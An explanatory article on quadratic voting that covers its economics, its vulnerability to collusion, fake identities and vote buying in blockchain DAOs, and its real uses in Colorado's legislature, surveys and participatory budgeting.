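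If the marginal utility of money is inversely proportional to wealth, the price of votes should be a share of wealth. One vote might cost 0.01 per cent of a person's wealth and two votes 0.04 per cent. Posner and Weyl suggest charging a share of income instead, which a tax office can observe more easily. But a wealthy person with a small income, such as a retired heiress, would then pay little for votes.

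The harder problem is deciding how much a dollar matters to each person. A wheelchair user who spends much of her income on care may need money more than a neighbour who earns the same, but tax returns don't show how much more. Comparing one person's well-being with another's also requires a moral judgement. A means test for voting might also offend people, even if it favoured the poor.

### Equal credits

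Posner and Weyl's other remedy is to give everyone the same budget of an artificial currency, which Lalley and Weyl later called voice credits. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* describes citizens dividing such a budget among several referendums, perhaps once every five years. Equal budgets give people an equal opportunity to influence decisions, so they also answer the objection that selling votes is illegitimate when wealth is unequal.

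Suppose the 100 voters also have a second proposal to decide, with 12 units at stake for each rich voter and 8 for each poor one. The two proposals are then worth $9 and $12 to a rich voter, and $1.50 and $2 to a poor one. The ratio is the same for rich and poor, so each voter, given 100 credits, buys 6 votes on the first proposal and 8 on the second. The first passes by 450 votes to 150. The marginal utility of money has no effect, because it changes both of a voter's dollar values by the same proportion. For the same reason, votes bought with credits don't show whether someone cares a lot about both proposals or little about either.

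Credits keep wealth out of the vote only if people cannot trade them. Otherwise the rich can buy them, as they can wherever votes come with tokens that are for sale. A poor voter might sell her credits for much less than they are worth to her side, because she would keep the whole payment while the other 74 poor voters would share the harm if the proposal failed. Posner and Weyl's defence of paying the poor for their influence may therefore not justify such a market, even if she needs the money more than the credits. A ban on transfers also needs a secret ballot, or a buyer could let a voter keep her credits and pay her to use them as he wished.

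### What equal credits leave unequal

People with equal budgets may still have unequal time to use them. Someone with two jobs may not vote, or may not have time to read about every question on a long ballot. As Kaplow and Kominers point out, people who turn out are not a random sample, and giving everyone the same number of credits doesn't change this.

Skill and organisation matter more than they do under majority rule, because a voter must decide where her credits will have the most effect. Suppose the ballot has 16 questions and only the first proposal is close. The 75 poor voters, who don't know this, divide their credits equally and buy 2.5 votes each on every question. The 25 rich voters belong to an association that has paid for polls, and on its advice they put all their credits on the first proposal, for 10 votes each. The rich voters defeat the proposal 250 votes to 187.5. Under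 majority rule, it would have passed 75 to 25.

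## How do collusion and false identities affect quadratic voting?

Under quadratic voting, each vote a person buys costs more than the one before, so the same votes are cheaper when several people share the purchase. One voter pays 100 credits for ten votes. If she finds three helpers and all four buy 2.5 votes, each pays 6.25 credits, and together they pay 25. In general, *n* people who split a purchase of *V* votes equally pay

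*n* × (*V*/*n*)² = *V*²/*n*

A voter with no helpers may invent them. If she divides 100 credits among four accounts, each buys 5 votes for 25 credits, and she has 20 votes instead of 10. With *B* credits and *n* accounts, she gets

*n* × √(*B*/*n*) = √*n* × √*B*

so her votes rise with the square root of the number of accounts. Neither trick would work if every vote cost one credit, because ten votes would then cost ten credits however many people bought them.

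This calculation assumes that the voter divides a fixed budget. If the organisers give every account its own 100 credits, four accounts can buy 40 votes, four times as many as an honest voter can. The gain is the same as under majority rule, where four accounts cast four votes. Voters who pay in money also have no fixed budget to divide. In the five-voter group, a supporter who registers under two extra names would buy one vote under each of her three names, for 3 dollars in total, and the proposal would pass by 5 votes to 4.

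### How large a conspiracy has to be

People who collude take one another's gains into account. Suppose that each vote raises a side's chance of winning by 2 percentage points. Acting alone, each of the three supporters buys 0.1 votes and each of the two opponents buys 0.2, so the proposal fails by 0.4 to 0.3. But the supporters have 30 dollars at stake in total, so a vote is worth 60 cents to them as a group. If they collude, each buys 0.3 votes, and the proposal passes by 0.9 to 0.4. Weyl shows that a colluding group of *M* people buys *M* times as many votes as its members would buy separately.

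Each supporter has a reason to cheat on the others, though, because her extra 0.2 votes cost her 8 cents and are worth only 4 cents to her. Most of the benefit goes to the other two. Weyl argues that this incentive to cheat would probably prevent serious harm in a large, evenly balanced electorate, especially if collusion were illegal and the authorities rewarded whistle-blowers.

The temptation to break a collusion agreement is weaker when one side is the clear favourite and a few people on the other side plan to buy the whole election. Once one of them has bought half the votes they need, the other half is well worth the price to her partner, so both have reason to keep their promise. Here Weyl relies more on outsiders to limit collusion. People who suspect a conspiracy expect a closer result and buy more votes, which makes the conspiracy more expensive. Under a VCG mechanism, suspicion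 wouldn't change anyone's best report.

Weyl estimated how many people would have to collude to do real damage in an electorate like California's in the 2008 referendum on gay marriage:

| Situation | Colluders needed |
|---|---|
| Nobody suspects them and they keep their promises | 3 to 7 |
| Nobody suspects them, but each is free to cheat | nearly 100 |
| The public expects collusion | about 1,000 |

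He assumed the worst case, in which the colluders are the people who feel most strongly on one side. One person posing as several would need one or two dozen identities if nobody suspected fraud, and hundreds of thousands if people expected it. These rough estimates assume that a few people have far more at stake than everyone else. If there is a firm limit on what anyone can have at stake, two unsuspected colluders may be enough, as under the pivot mechanism.

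Weyl concludes that the authorities would probably notice a group large enough to matter. That is plausible for a secret plot, but a thousand people is not many for a church, a union or a political party, which can coordinate openly. Their members may also be less tempted to cheat on the group's agreement, because they spend partly out of loyalty.

### Trading support

When voters have equal budgets of credits, they can collude by swapping support. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) studied grants from Optimism, a blockchain project that rewards useful work after it is done. The first round of grants used quadratic voting with a fixed list of selected voters.

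Suppose two voters have 100 credits each, and each cares about only one project. Alone, each gives her project 10 votes. If each spends half her credits on the other's project, each project gets about 7.07 votes from each voter, or 14.14 in total. The swap multiplies each voter's influence by √2, and identity checks cannot prevent it, because both voters are real.

However, a voter who breaks her promise does even better. If she spends all 100 credits on her own project, it gets 17.1 votes and her partner's gets 7.1. The swap is therefore safe only if the two trust each other or can check each other's votes.

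### Buying other people's votes

Much of the recent research on these attacks concerns *decentralised autonomous organisations* (DAOs), online groups that hold shared funds and carry out their decisions through programs on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. Members usually have one vote for every token they own, and anybody can buy tokens. Some designers prefer *square-root voting*, which gives a member with 100 tokens 10 votes. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (Ballandies, Spychiger and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the principle of quadratic voting applied to token holdings. But members keep their tokens after voting, so their number of votes reflects how much they own rather than how much they care, and the proofs that QV is efficient don't apply.

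Square-root voting reduces the power of the largest holders, known as *whales*, but it can make bribery cheaper. *DAO voting mechanism resistant to whale and collusion problems* (Tamai and Kasahara, 2024) assumes that members demand bribes in proportion to their tokens, because a harmful proposal would reduce the tokens' value. In its example, four members hold 1, 1, 4 and 9 tokens. With one vote per token, a briber needs 8 of the 15 votes, and the cheapest way to get them is to bribe the member with 9 tokens. If each member's votes equal the square root of their tokens, the members have 1, 1, 2 and 3 votes. The briber then needs 4 of the 7 votes and can get them from the first three members, who together hold 6 tokens, so the bribes cost a third less.

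The difference disappears if everyone holds the same number of tokens. In simulations with unequal holdings and 10 to 100 members, larger groups cost less to bribe under the square-root rule, but group size hardly affected the cost under linear voting.

These results assume that small holders don't charge more when their votes count for more, which *DAO Decentralization* (2023) proves is the crucial condition. Members who care about the result should demand a larger bribe when they have more influence, and this cancels the briber's advantage. Members who don't care will sell at the old price. Many members probably care little, since *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes low participation as widespread in DAOs.

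Vote buying is already a business in some blockchain projects. *B-Privacy* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2025) reports a market worth more than 250 million dollars for votes in Curve, a financial protocol. It also reports that LobbyFi, a vote-buying service, controls 8 to 14 per cent of the votes on major proposals at Arbitrum.

Tamai and Kasahara's remedy is to give more votes to members who agree to hold their tokens for a long time. In their model, the briber pays least if the members he bribes sell early, before the harmful proposal lowers the price. Those members can't lock up their tokens for long, so they have little voting power. The drawback is that honest members can't sell their locked tokens when they need the money. Tamai and Kasahara also concede that the remedy may fail if a member divides her tokens among several accounts.

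### Splitting tokens among accounts

On most blockchains, anyone can open as many accounts as they like, but they pay fees to move tokens into each one and to vote from it. Some supporters of square-root voting argued that these fees would be enough to discourage people from splitting their tokens across accounts. Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026) calculated the effect of these fees in *Concave is the New Linear*.

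Suppose an attacker has a budget worth *a* tokens and each account costs *c* tokens in fees. She should divide her tokens equally, because moving a token from a larger account to a smaller one adds votes. With *n* accounts, each holds *a*/*n* − *c* tokens after fees, so her total number of votes is

*n* × √(*a*/*n* − *c*) = √(*an* − *cn*²)

This is largest when *n* = *a*/(2*c*). Each account then holds *c* tokens, so half her budget goes on fees, and

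votes = *a* / (2√*c*)

If the fee is one token per account, an attacker with 1,000 tokens can open 500 accounts and cast one vote from each. An honest member with 1,000 tokens in one account can cast about 32 votes. With 10,000 tokens each, the attacker has 5,000 votes and the honest member has 100. The attacker's votes grow in proportion to her wealth, which the square root was meant to prevent, while the rule still limits the votes of anyone who keeps her tokens in one account.

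A different formula wouldn't help. Bennett and colleagues prove that votes can grow at least in proportion to wealth under any rule based only on each account's balance. If an account with four tokens gets any votes, an attacker can open many such accounts, and twice the money will pay for about twice as many. Kovalchuk, Rodinko and colleagues (2025) seem to be mistaken when they say, in *Enhancing Decentralization in Blockchain Decision-Making Through Quadratic Voting and Its Generalization*, that false identities are not a threat to a version of square-root voting in which members can use all their votes on every proposal. In that version, four accounts with 25 tokens each would still cast 20 votes on every proposal, while one account with 100 tokens would cast 10.

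Bennett and colleagues assume in their proof that accounts aren't tied to people, so an attacker's five-hundredth account is no harder to create than her first. Lalley and Weyl assume in their case for quadratic voting that each voter has exactly one identity, and they warned against using quadratic voting for important decisions without a way to verify this.

Bennett and colleagues estimated the cost of an attack on five large DAOs. For each DAO's ten most recent finished proposals as of April 2026, they calculated how much money an attacker would have needed to match all the votes that members cast. The table shows the average for each DAO.

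| Organisation | One vote per token | Square-root voting, with splitting | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENS | $9.7 million | $6,600 | 1,472 |
| Compound | $11.6 million | $6,400 | 1,820 |
| ZKsync | $40.7 million | $34,700 | 1,172 |
| Arbitrum | $72.2 million | $24,000 | 3,006 |
| Uniswap | $302.6 million | $74,900 | 4,039 |

The ratios compare two voting rules, so they don't measure the gain from splitting alone. At Uniswap, which runs a token exchange, an attacker who kept her 74,900 dollars in one account would have had only 1/259 of the votes she needed. To get enough votes with that one account, she would have needed about 259² times as much money, or roughly 5 billion dollars. If she split her tokens instead, the formulas imply that she would need about 130,000 accounts, at a fee of about 28 cents each. The square root would therefore make Uniswap much harder for a large token holder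 to capture with one account, but much easier to capture by splitting tokens among many.

The calculation assumes that no extra voters turn out to stop the attack. Bennett and colleagues cite research showing that only about 5 per cent of tokens take part in a typical DAO vote. If the owners of the other tokens also voted, and held similar amounts, the attack would cost about 20 times as much. At Uniswap that would be 1.5 million dollars, about 0.5 per cent of 302.6 million.

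### Checking that each voter is one person

The obvious defence is to verify identities, as ordinary elections do. *SmartphoneDemocracy* (2025) describes a system for voting by phone that relies on a new European digital identity and encrypts each vote before it leaves the phone. To verify identities, a DAO with members all over the world would have to accept identity documents from many countries, exclude people without them, and give up the anonymity that attracts some of its members.

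*Proof of personhood* is an attempt to give each person one credential without relying on a government. Worldcoin uses biometric scans, BrightID examines people's social connections, and Gitcoin Passport collects evidence of identity from several sources. Bennett and colleagues find that existing systems have difficulty protecting privacy, including everyone and preventing fraud at the same time. When millions of dollars are at stake, an attacker can afford to buy people's credentials or create false ones.

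If credentials are for sale, their price adds to *c*, the cost of each account, but the cost of an attack rises only with the square root of *c*. If each account at Uniswap cost 28 dollars instead of 28 cents, the attack would cost ten times as much, about 750,000 dollars, and require about 13,000 accounts. Proof of personhood therefore protects a vote mainly by limiting how many credentials an attacker can get, not by making each one moderately expensive.

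Registration fees have the same weakness, and refundable deposits only tie up the attacker's money. A fee that rose steeply with each extra account could stop her, but the organisation would have to know which accounts were hers.

Bennett and colleagues would therefore combine square-root voting with other safeguards. A proposal might also have to pass a second ballot with one vote per token, so an attacker would still need the full 302.6 million dollars at Uniswap. But this would let whales block proposals, restoring much of the power that the square root took from them. Alternatively, a proposal might need support from a minimum number of verified people. An attacker would then have to obtain that many credentials, but so would the supporters of every honest proposal.

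*DAO Decentralization* argues that a large token holder could get around quadratic voting by bribing other voters, even with reliable identity checks. It presents a prototype of a *Dark DAO*, a program for buying votes that leaves no trace and ensures both sides keep the bargain.

### Ballots that voters cannot prove

Secret ballots make bribery less attractive, because a voter can take the money and then vote as she likes. They should also discourage swaps like the one between the two Optimism voters.

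Even if votes are hidden from observers, voters can still be bribed or coerced if they can reveal how they voted. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026) describes two stronger protections. *Receipt-freeness* means that a voter cannot give anyone else evidence of how she voted. *Coercion resistance* means that she cannot prove how she voted even if the person pressuring her takes part in the voting process. *SmartphoneDemocracy* offers substantial receipt-freeness but not full coercion resistance, because a briber could watch the voter's screen.

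Quadratic voting systems in DAOs usually publish everyone's choices, according to *QV-net* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The system proposed in that paper encrypts the ballots and lets anyone calculate the result, so voters don't have to trust an official to count it. In tests based on real DAO votes, voting took a few milliseconds and counting took at most 255 milliseconds. But the system applies its rules to accounts, so it doesn't stop one person from using several. *Secrecy and Verifiability* also describes decentralised systems, in which nobody can count ballots individually, as unsuitable for large elections.

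Kovalchuk and colleagues warn that people who vote last can exploit what they know about earlier votes. Under QV, someone who sees that the other side leads by 10 votes knows that slightly more than 100 credits will overturn the result. Some DAOs prevent such last-minute calculations by encrypting ballots until voting ends and then publishing them, but a briber can still wait to see the published ballots before paying.

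Published totals can also reveal how individuals voted when people cast different numbers of votes. In an example from Breckenridge and colleagues, one voter has 1.2 votes and everyone else has exactly 1, so the option whose total ends in .2 must be the one she chose. They tested such inferences on 3,844 past DAO proposals and recovered a significant fraction of individual votes from the totals alone. Under QV, a voter's remaining credits also reveal how many votes she cast. If she had 100 credits before voting on one proposal and has 84 afterwards, she spent 16 and so cast 4 votes.

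Breckenridge and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the totals while still announcing the true winner. The later published version of *B-Privacy* reports that this made bribery about 3.5 times as expensive across 2,503 proposals in 27 DAOs. The noise also makes the public record less exact, and it helps less when a few large token holders decide the outcome, since the result alone may then reveal how they voted.

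### Discounting people who vote alike

An organisation could also look for accounts that behave as if one person controlled them. Kovalchuk and colleagues mention a 2024 proposal by Lei and colleagues that combines quadratic voting with admission rules and a check for similar voting patterns. Fábrega and colleagues developed a more general method, which treats voters whose interests align across many votes as a single bloc, estimates those interests from voting records, and measures how evenly tokens are spread among the blocs. Splitting one person's tokens among several accounts doesn't change this measure, because all the accounts fall into the same bloc.

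Their method measures how concentrated power is and doesn't determine how many votes anyone gets, but an organisation could use similar groups to discount votes. If it pooled each group's credits before taking the square root, four accounts in the same group that spent 25 credits each would have 10 votes in total, the same as one account that spent 100.

But honest people with shared interests also vote alike. Suppose the ten wheelchair users each spend 100 credits on the ramps, for a total of 100 votes, and their ninety neighbours each spend one credit against them, for 90. The ramps pass. But if the wheelchair users have similar needs on many other questions, the organisation may treat them as one bloc, which would leave them with √1,000, or about 32 votes. The neighbours agree about the ramps but about little else, so they keep all 90 votes and the ramps fail. An attacker could avoid the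 discount by making her accounts disagree on questions she doesn't care about. The organisation would also need a record of how each account voted, which a secret ballot hides.

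## What happened when people used quadratic voting?

People may be able to use quadratic voting without their votes showing how much they care, and votes that do show this may not lead the group to better decisions. Whether decisions improve is the hardest to test. In the laboratory tests of storable votes, the experimenters could calculate the best possible result because they had told students what each proposal was worth to them. Nobody knows these values for real political questions, so researchers need some other measure of what is at stake.

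### Four Californian propositions

Casella and Sanchez had 647 Californians each divide 100 points among four propositions. They then randomly gave half the sample a storable-votes ballot, with one bonus vote in addition to four regular votes, and the other half a simplified form of QV. To encourage people to take the vote seriously, they promised 250 dollars to an organisation supporting any proposition that passed.

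The QV ballot had no credits or prices. Each person chose one colour of vote and then the propositions on which to use it.

| Colour | Number of votes | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Green | 3 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Yellow | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Red | 1 | 2 | 2 |

These weights are close to those quadratic voting would give. Someone who splits four credits equally among *n* propositions gets √(4/*n*) votes on each, which is 1 vote for four propositions, 1.15 for three, 1.41 for two and 2 for one. People using the colours didn't have to do this arithmetic, but they couldn't support one proposition strongly and another weakly.

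Neither system changed the result on any proposition. The closest contest was over a proposition to make police check immigration status. In the QV half of the sample, it lost by 136 voters to 130 under majority rule and by 124.6 to 124.4 under QV.

To simulate other electorates, Casella and Sanchez drew people at random from each half to make 10,000 new groups of about 300. They tried four assumptions: that people vote as they actually had, as a statistical model of their choices predicts, as theory recommends, or half the time as theory recommends and otherwise at random. The table shows averages across these assumptions. The gains are improvements over tossing coins, as a percentage of what a perfectly efficient rule would achieve.

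| Sample and system | Gain under majority rule | Gain under the new system | Groups in which a minority won at least once | Share of those groups that lost by it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QV half, QV | 94% | 98% | 30% | 31% |
| Storable-votes half, storable votes | 71% | 85% | 35% | 11% |
| Both halves, QV | 89% | 97% | 34% | 13% |
| Both halves, storable votes | 89% | 94% | 18% | 14% |

The first two rows don't show which system is better, because majority rule was, by chance, already nearly perfect in the QV half. Minority victories there could add little and often did harm. When Casella and Sanchez combined the halves, QV produced almost twice as many minority victories as the other system, and they were harmful about equally often under both. The combined figures leave out the first assumption, because each person had used only one system.

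Both systems did better than majority rule on average, but none of the differences in average gain within a sample was statistically significant. In simulations using the QV votes that people had chosen, 36 per cent of the groups in which a minority won were worse off as a result. This was partly because 40 per cent of people chose the single red vote, which gave them more influence over one proposition but none over the other three. In theory, only 24 per cent should have chosen it. Casella and Sanchez found that QV worked better in their data if everyone also cast a regular vote on each proposition, which limits the damage from such choices.

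The study probably overstates how often QV would overturn a majority. Casella and Sanchez picked propositions that seemed unlikely to produce a landslide and that some voters would feel strongly about. Their simulated electorates were also small. Among 300 people, chance alone can turn a six-vote defeat into a victory, but among millions of people with the same mix of opinions, the same side would win almost every time.

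The 100 points are also a limited measure of success. Like QV with equal budgets, they show only how much each person cares about one issue relative to the others, so a test based on them could not detect the mistakes this causes.

### Votes instead of ratings

Surveys usually measure opinions with *Likert scales*, on which people choose an answer such as "somewhat in favour" or "very strongly against". Respondents can claim to feel very strongly about every issue. In *Quadratic voting in the wild* (2017), Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues tested whether a budget of credits would reveal more than a Likert scale does.

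In February 2016, researchers asked registered American voters about ten policies, including a ban on abortion, a higher minimum wage and background checks for gun buyers. They randomly assigned people to three groups. In the first, 1,095 people used a seven-point Likert scale. In the second, 1,048 used quadratic voting with 100 credits, and in the third, 1,055 used both methods in turn.

People coped with QV reasonably well. Of those assigned to it, 65 per cent finished the survey, compared with 68 per cent of those assigned to the Likert scale. After watching a 90-second introduction, the QV group took 132 seconds to vote, while the Likert group took 102 seconds to give their ratings. The QV group rated the experience 7.9 out of 10, slightly below the Likert group's 8.5. Some complained that they couldn't express how they really felt because each extra vote used up more of their budget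 than the last.

People in the QV group also revised their answers about five times each, compared with once in the Likert group. Quarfoot and colleagues take this as a sign of more careful thought. That may be partly right, but people who run out of credits have to change an earlier answer even if they haven't reconsidered the issue.

QV consistently produced fewer extreme answers, largely because the credit budget limits them. With 100 credits to spend on ten policies, a respondent can buy three votes on every policy for 90 credits and a fourth vote on one of them for 7 more, but she cannot take an extreme position on all ten. In the group that used both methods, 13.1 per cent of people gave the strongest possible rating to at least eight policies, but only 7.2 per cent cast three or more votes on that many.

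A better test is whether the votes predict what people do. At the end of the survey, Quarfoot and colleagues asked which issues people wanted more information about so that they could take action. Among those who gave a policy the highest Likert rating, 42.3 per cent asked for information about it, compared with 42.8 per cent of those who cast three or more votes for it under QV. But QV also divided these strong supporters into smaller groups, and people who had cast four or more votes were more likely to ask than people who had cast three. A Likert scale with more steps might have separated some of these supporters too, and ticking a box to ask for information takes little commitment.

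Equal vote budgets can also hide differences between groups. On the minimum wage and equal pay for women, strong Democrats, weak Democrats and independents who leaned Democratic gave noticeably different ratings but voted much more alike under QV. Quarfoot and colleagues suggest that Americans may be less divided than ratings imply. Another explanation is that strong Democrats care more about politics in general, which QV can't show because everyone gets the same budget, though ratings can.

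Quarfoot and colleagues also noticed that surprisingly few people cast no votes on a given policy. They suspect people were using up leftover credits. Someone who buys four votes on each of her six favourite policies has four credits left. That isn't enough for a fifth vote on any of them, which costs 9 more, but she can buy one vote on each of the four policies she had meant to skip. Letting people buy fractions of a vote or save credits for later would remove the temptation.

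### Do the votes predict what people do?

Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*, ran a more demanding test with a representative sample of 3,551 American adults. In October 2018, they split the sample into three groups and asked each group about ten policies. The first group answered on a Likert scale. The second used the same scale and also said how important each issue was to them personally, and the researchers multiplied the two answers. The third used QV with 100 credits.

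The researchers then gave people chances to act on their opinions. Everyone had entered a lottery with 40 prizes of $100, and each person decided how much she would give, if she won, to a group campaigning for or against gun control or immigration. She could keep the rest.

Four months later, 1,569 of the respondents took part in a second round. They could write to senators about real bills on abortion and the minimum wage. They also decided how much lottery money to share with a stranger. They could change the amount after learning that he had donated to one group favouring immigration and another opposing gun control. Most people agreed with one donation and disagreed with the other, so they had to decide which issue mattered more to them.

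Ordinary ratings predicted donations fairly well. People who said they felt strongly about gun control gave more money than people who said they felt mildly. But so many respondents chose the strongest answer in favour that this group included plenty who gave nothing. Under QV, these non-donors tended to cast fewer votes than the donors did.

Cavaillé and colleagues compared the methods by how much behaviour differed between the two ends of each scale. For donations to gun groups, the difference was 0.59 standard deviations larger under QV than under the Likert scale. In the second round, the QV figures were at least twice the Likert figures. Adding the question about importance to the Likert scale raised its figures by at most half, but the second round was too small to rule out that this worked as well as QV.

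Some of QV's advantage may come from how the researchers scaled the answers. They set the ends of the QV scale at seven votes for and seven against, where few people answered. If two methods sort people equally well, but one method's answers all fall in the middle half of its scale, the line relating its answers to behaviour will be twice as steep. Such bunching is likely in the 2016 survey, where 59 per cent of QV answers lay between two votes against and two votes for. Cavaillé and colleagues acknowledge that QV did little to reduce the noise in people's answers.

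Still, the votes contained information that the ratings missed. In the ratings, nearly all men and women strongly supported equal pay. Under QV, people who cast more votes for equal pay were more likely to be women. People who had just had a child or planned to have one cast more votes for paid parental leave. This suggests that votes from a limited budget partly track what people have at stake and not just their feelings, which matters for the argument that influence should match stakes.

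About 6 per cent of respondents dropped out of the QV survey, compared with 1 per cent in the other surveys. Apart from a 90-second video, answering with QV took about as long as giving both ratings and importance. In a short survey, adding a question about importance to the ratings could be a reasonable substitute for QV.

### Ranking bills in Colorado

The best-documented use of QV by a public body began in the Colorado House of Representatives in 2019. According to The Colorado Sun (2019), about 40 million dollars was set aside for new programmes, but the more than 100 bills seeking that money would have cost over 120 million dollars in total. Party leaders usually decided which bills to fund. The year before, Chris Hansen, the Democrat in charge of the House Appropriations Committee, had let each House Democrat vote for 15 bills, but this produced what he called a "big blob" of bills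 with about the same support.

In 2019 the 41 House Democrats each received 100 credits to spend on 107 bills. Nobody spent all 100 on one bill. A bill on equal pay for women came first with 60 votes, so some of the 41 must have bought more than one. Hansen was pleased with the clearer ranking, and Bloomberg Businessweek's *A New Way of Voting That Makes Zealotry Expensive* said that QV had passed its first real political test "with flying colors".

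The legislators could evidently use the system, but it is less clear that their votes measured how much they cared. Two of the session's most significant proposals, one to legalise sports betting and one to ask voters to end taxpayer refunds permanently, received few votes. Hansen thought his colleagues had correctly realised that these would get money wherever they ranked. That was a sensible way to use credits, but it means a bill could have a low total either because nobody cared about it or because everybody expected it to get money anyway. People answering a survey have no reason to hold back votes in this way, so evidence that votes reveal intensity in surveys may not apply when money depends on the result.

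Ranking bills by votes also ignores what they cost. Suppose 20 million dollars remain, and the next bill has 60 votes and costs all of it. Two bills further down cost 10 million each and have 40 votes each, or 80 together. If votes measure value, the legislature should skip the more popular bill and fund the other two. The proofs that QV is efficient concern choices between options, not the division of a budget among projects with different prices.

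The result was only advisory. Leaders combined the House list with one from the Senate and funded more than 40 bills, partly by trimming the cost of lower priorities. They paid for an overhaul of sales tax collection even though it had ranked low in both chambers. Hansen said the Democrats would undoubtedly have funded many of the same bills under any procedure.

The Senate's Democrats had just ranked their favourite bills, because they were worried about glitches in the new software. Rachel Zenzinger, who led the Senate's appropriations committee, thought ranking was more straightforward and led to a similar outcome. The two lists can't be compared fairly, because House members mostly chose bills that had started in the House and may not have known much about the Senate's.

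The legislature used QV again in 2021, 2022 and 2023, according to *Quadratic Voting in Colorado* by RadicalxChange, the non-profit organisation that helped to run the polls. In 2021 Democrats in both chambers voted on more than 80 bills competing for 50 million dollars. Senate Republicans held their own poll in 2022, but KUNC's *Colorado Democrats are eliminating secrecy from a survey they use* (2024) reported that only Democrats had used the system regularly.

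### Secret ballots in a public legislature

As legislators came to rely on the poll, its secrecy became a problem. Senator Kerry Donovan's bill to spend $3 million a year on investigating the causes of wildfires passed the Senate unanimously in 2022, then died in the House without another hearing. KUNC's *A secret ballot system at Colorado's statehouse is quietly killing bills* (2022) reported that Donovan blamed the bill's low ranking in the QV poll. Nobody outside the party could check this because its leaders refused to release the results.

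Donovan's explanation is plausible but unproven. If she is right, the bill's popularity may have hurt it, because colleagues who assumed that such an uncontroversial bill would be funded anyway had good reason to spend their credits on other bills.

Hansen defended the secrecy, saying it protected members from peer pressure and so revealed what they really wanted. Donovan replied that lobbyists knew when the poll took place and emailed members beforehand, asking them to prioritise particular bills. A secret ballot allows such requests but prevents lobbyists from checking whether members complied.

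In July 2023 the Public Trust Institute, a conservative group, and David Fornof, a Colorado resident, sued the legislature, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado conservatives sue to block 'quadratic voting' by legislative Democrats* (2023). The legislators argued that the poll was neither a meeting nor a formal vote, because each member filled it in alone and every bill still needed public hearings and votes before it could become law.

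Judge David Goldberg disagreed in the Denver District Court's *Order re: Determination of Questions of Law* (January 2024). Colorado's open meetings law covers the decision-making process as well as the final vote, and he found that ranking bills was part of that process. He also found that legislators had in effect held a meeting in stages by sending separate ballots to an outside organisation, which combined them and returned the totals. The law also bans secret ballots, and RadicalxChange had deleted the individual votes. The judge forbade the legislators to use QV without full transparency, but he called QV itself useful and lawful if they followed the open meetings law.

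That April the Democrats published each member's votes for the first time, according to KUNC's *Colorado Democrats eliminate secrecy from bill ranking survey and reveal spending priorities* (2024). The new survey may no longer have used quadratic prices. KUNC described it as the old survey without the anonymity, but Goodland wrote in *The votes are in and here's what Colorado lawmakers want to spend* that a new process had replaced the quadratic one. About 22 million dollars was available, some of it already committed. Members were still asking which kinds of bills the process covered at a meeting the day before voting opened, recorded in Colorado House Democrats' *House Democrats Caucus Meeting* (2024).

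In *Plural Voting in the Colorado State Legislature*, RadicalxChange now treats the case as a lesson in transparency for public bodies. But publishing the votes also makes it safer for members to swap support for each other's bills. Secrecy discourages such swaps but prevents constituents from judging their representatives. It is easier to justify when ordinary citizens vote, because they don't have to answer to anyone for their choices.

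### Agencies, a hackathon and a party congress

Officials in Colorado's executive branch also used QV. In June 2020, groups from different agencies used it to choose their goals for the year. They practised by voting on their favourite Colorado sports teams, then heard arguments for each proposed goal before voting on the goals. Later, a task force of ten public and private agencies voted on 19 proposals for behavioural health and found strong support for creating a new state agency. The governor endorsed the idea, but in other cases his office did not adopt the results, which RadicalxChange says disappointed some participants.

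These groups discussed the options before voting, so their choices can't be credited to QV alone. A proposal with strong support might have come first under almost any method. According to the reports, several agency leaders went on to use QV for other decisions, which suggests that small groups of officials find it practical.

Taiwan's Presidential Hackathon, a competition for projects that serve the public, gave each judge 99 points to spend on votes, with n votes for a project using n² points. A judge who cast nine votes for one project used 81 points. The remaining 18 were too few for a tenth vote, which needed 19, but enough for four votes for a second project and one each for two more. A judge therefore could not use all 99 points on one project. Judges had followed one another in earlier years, and the organisers, who wanted to stop this, considered the vote a success. But an improvement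 from one year to the next could also come from a change in the judges or the entries.

Volt Germany, the German branch of a pro-European party, used QV at a congress in Leipzig to decide which topics mattered most in its manifesto. The ballots showed how strongly members felt about each topic as well as how the topics ranked. On education, most members cast two or three votes and a smaller group cast between five and seven, while on the economy most cast between zero and three. The city council of Gramado in Brazil has also used QV to set its priorities for the year and agree on tax amendments.

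In all these cases, a group wanted a list of priorities and QV produced one, but it's unclear whether the quadratic prices were necessary. In *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting* (2023), survey respondents tried two ballots for dividing public money among projects. One asked them to rank the projects, and the other gave them a budget of votes to divide among the projects at a constant price per vote. On average, they rated the vote budget 7.63 out of 10 for letting them express their preferences, compared with 6.06 for the ranking, and 75 per cent preferred the vote budget. People may like having a vote budget whether or not each extra vote costs more than the last.

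The Swiss city of Aarau used such a constant-price ballot in 2023 to divide 50,000 francs among 33 projects proposed by residents. Pournaras (2025), in *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience*, reports that 1,703 people voted, about 12 per cent of those eligible. Each voter had to divide ten points among at least three projects, which prevented anyone from putting everything on one favourite. Quadratic voting also discourages this, but it requires calculating squares. A voter in Aarau could still give eight points to one project and one each to two others, though Pournaras says that few did.

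Aarau also took account of what projects cost, which Colorado's ranking did not. Its counting method, *equal shares*, gives each voter an equal part of the money to put towards projects she supports, so one expensive project can't use up everyone's share just because it has the most points. Researchers surveyed 3,593 people before the vote and 808 afterwards, and compared the outcome with what the usual method of funding the most popular projects would have produced. Residents, including some whose projects lost, found the new approach fairer. A similar study that gave some voters quadratic prices could test whether those prices lead to better decisions than a simple budget.

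## How does quadratic funding divide money among projects?

Under *quadratic funding (QF)*, people give their own money to the projects they like, whereas residents in Aarau used points to divide money that the city had set aside. A matching fund tops up the donations, favouring projects with many small donors over those with one large donor.

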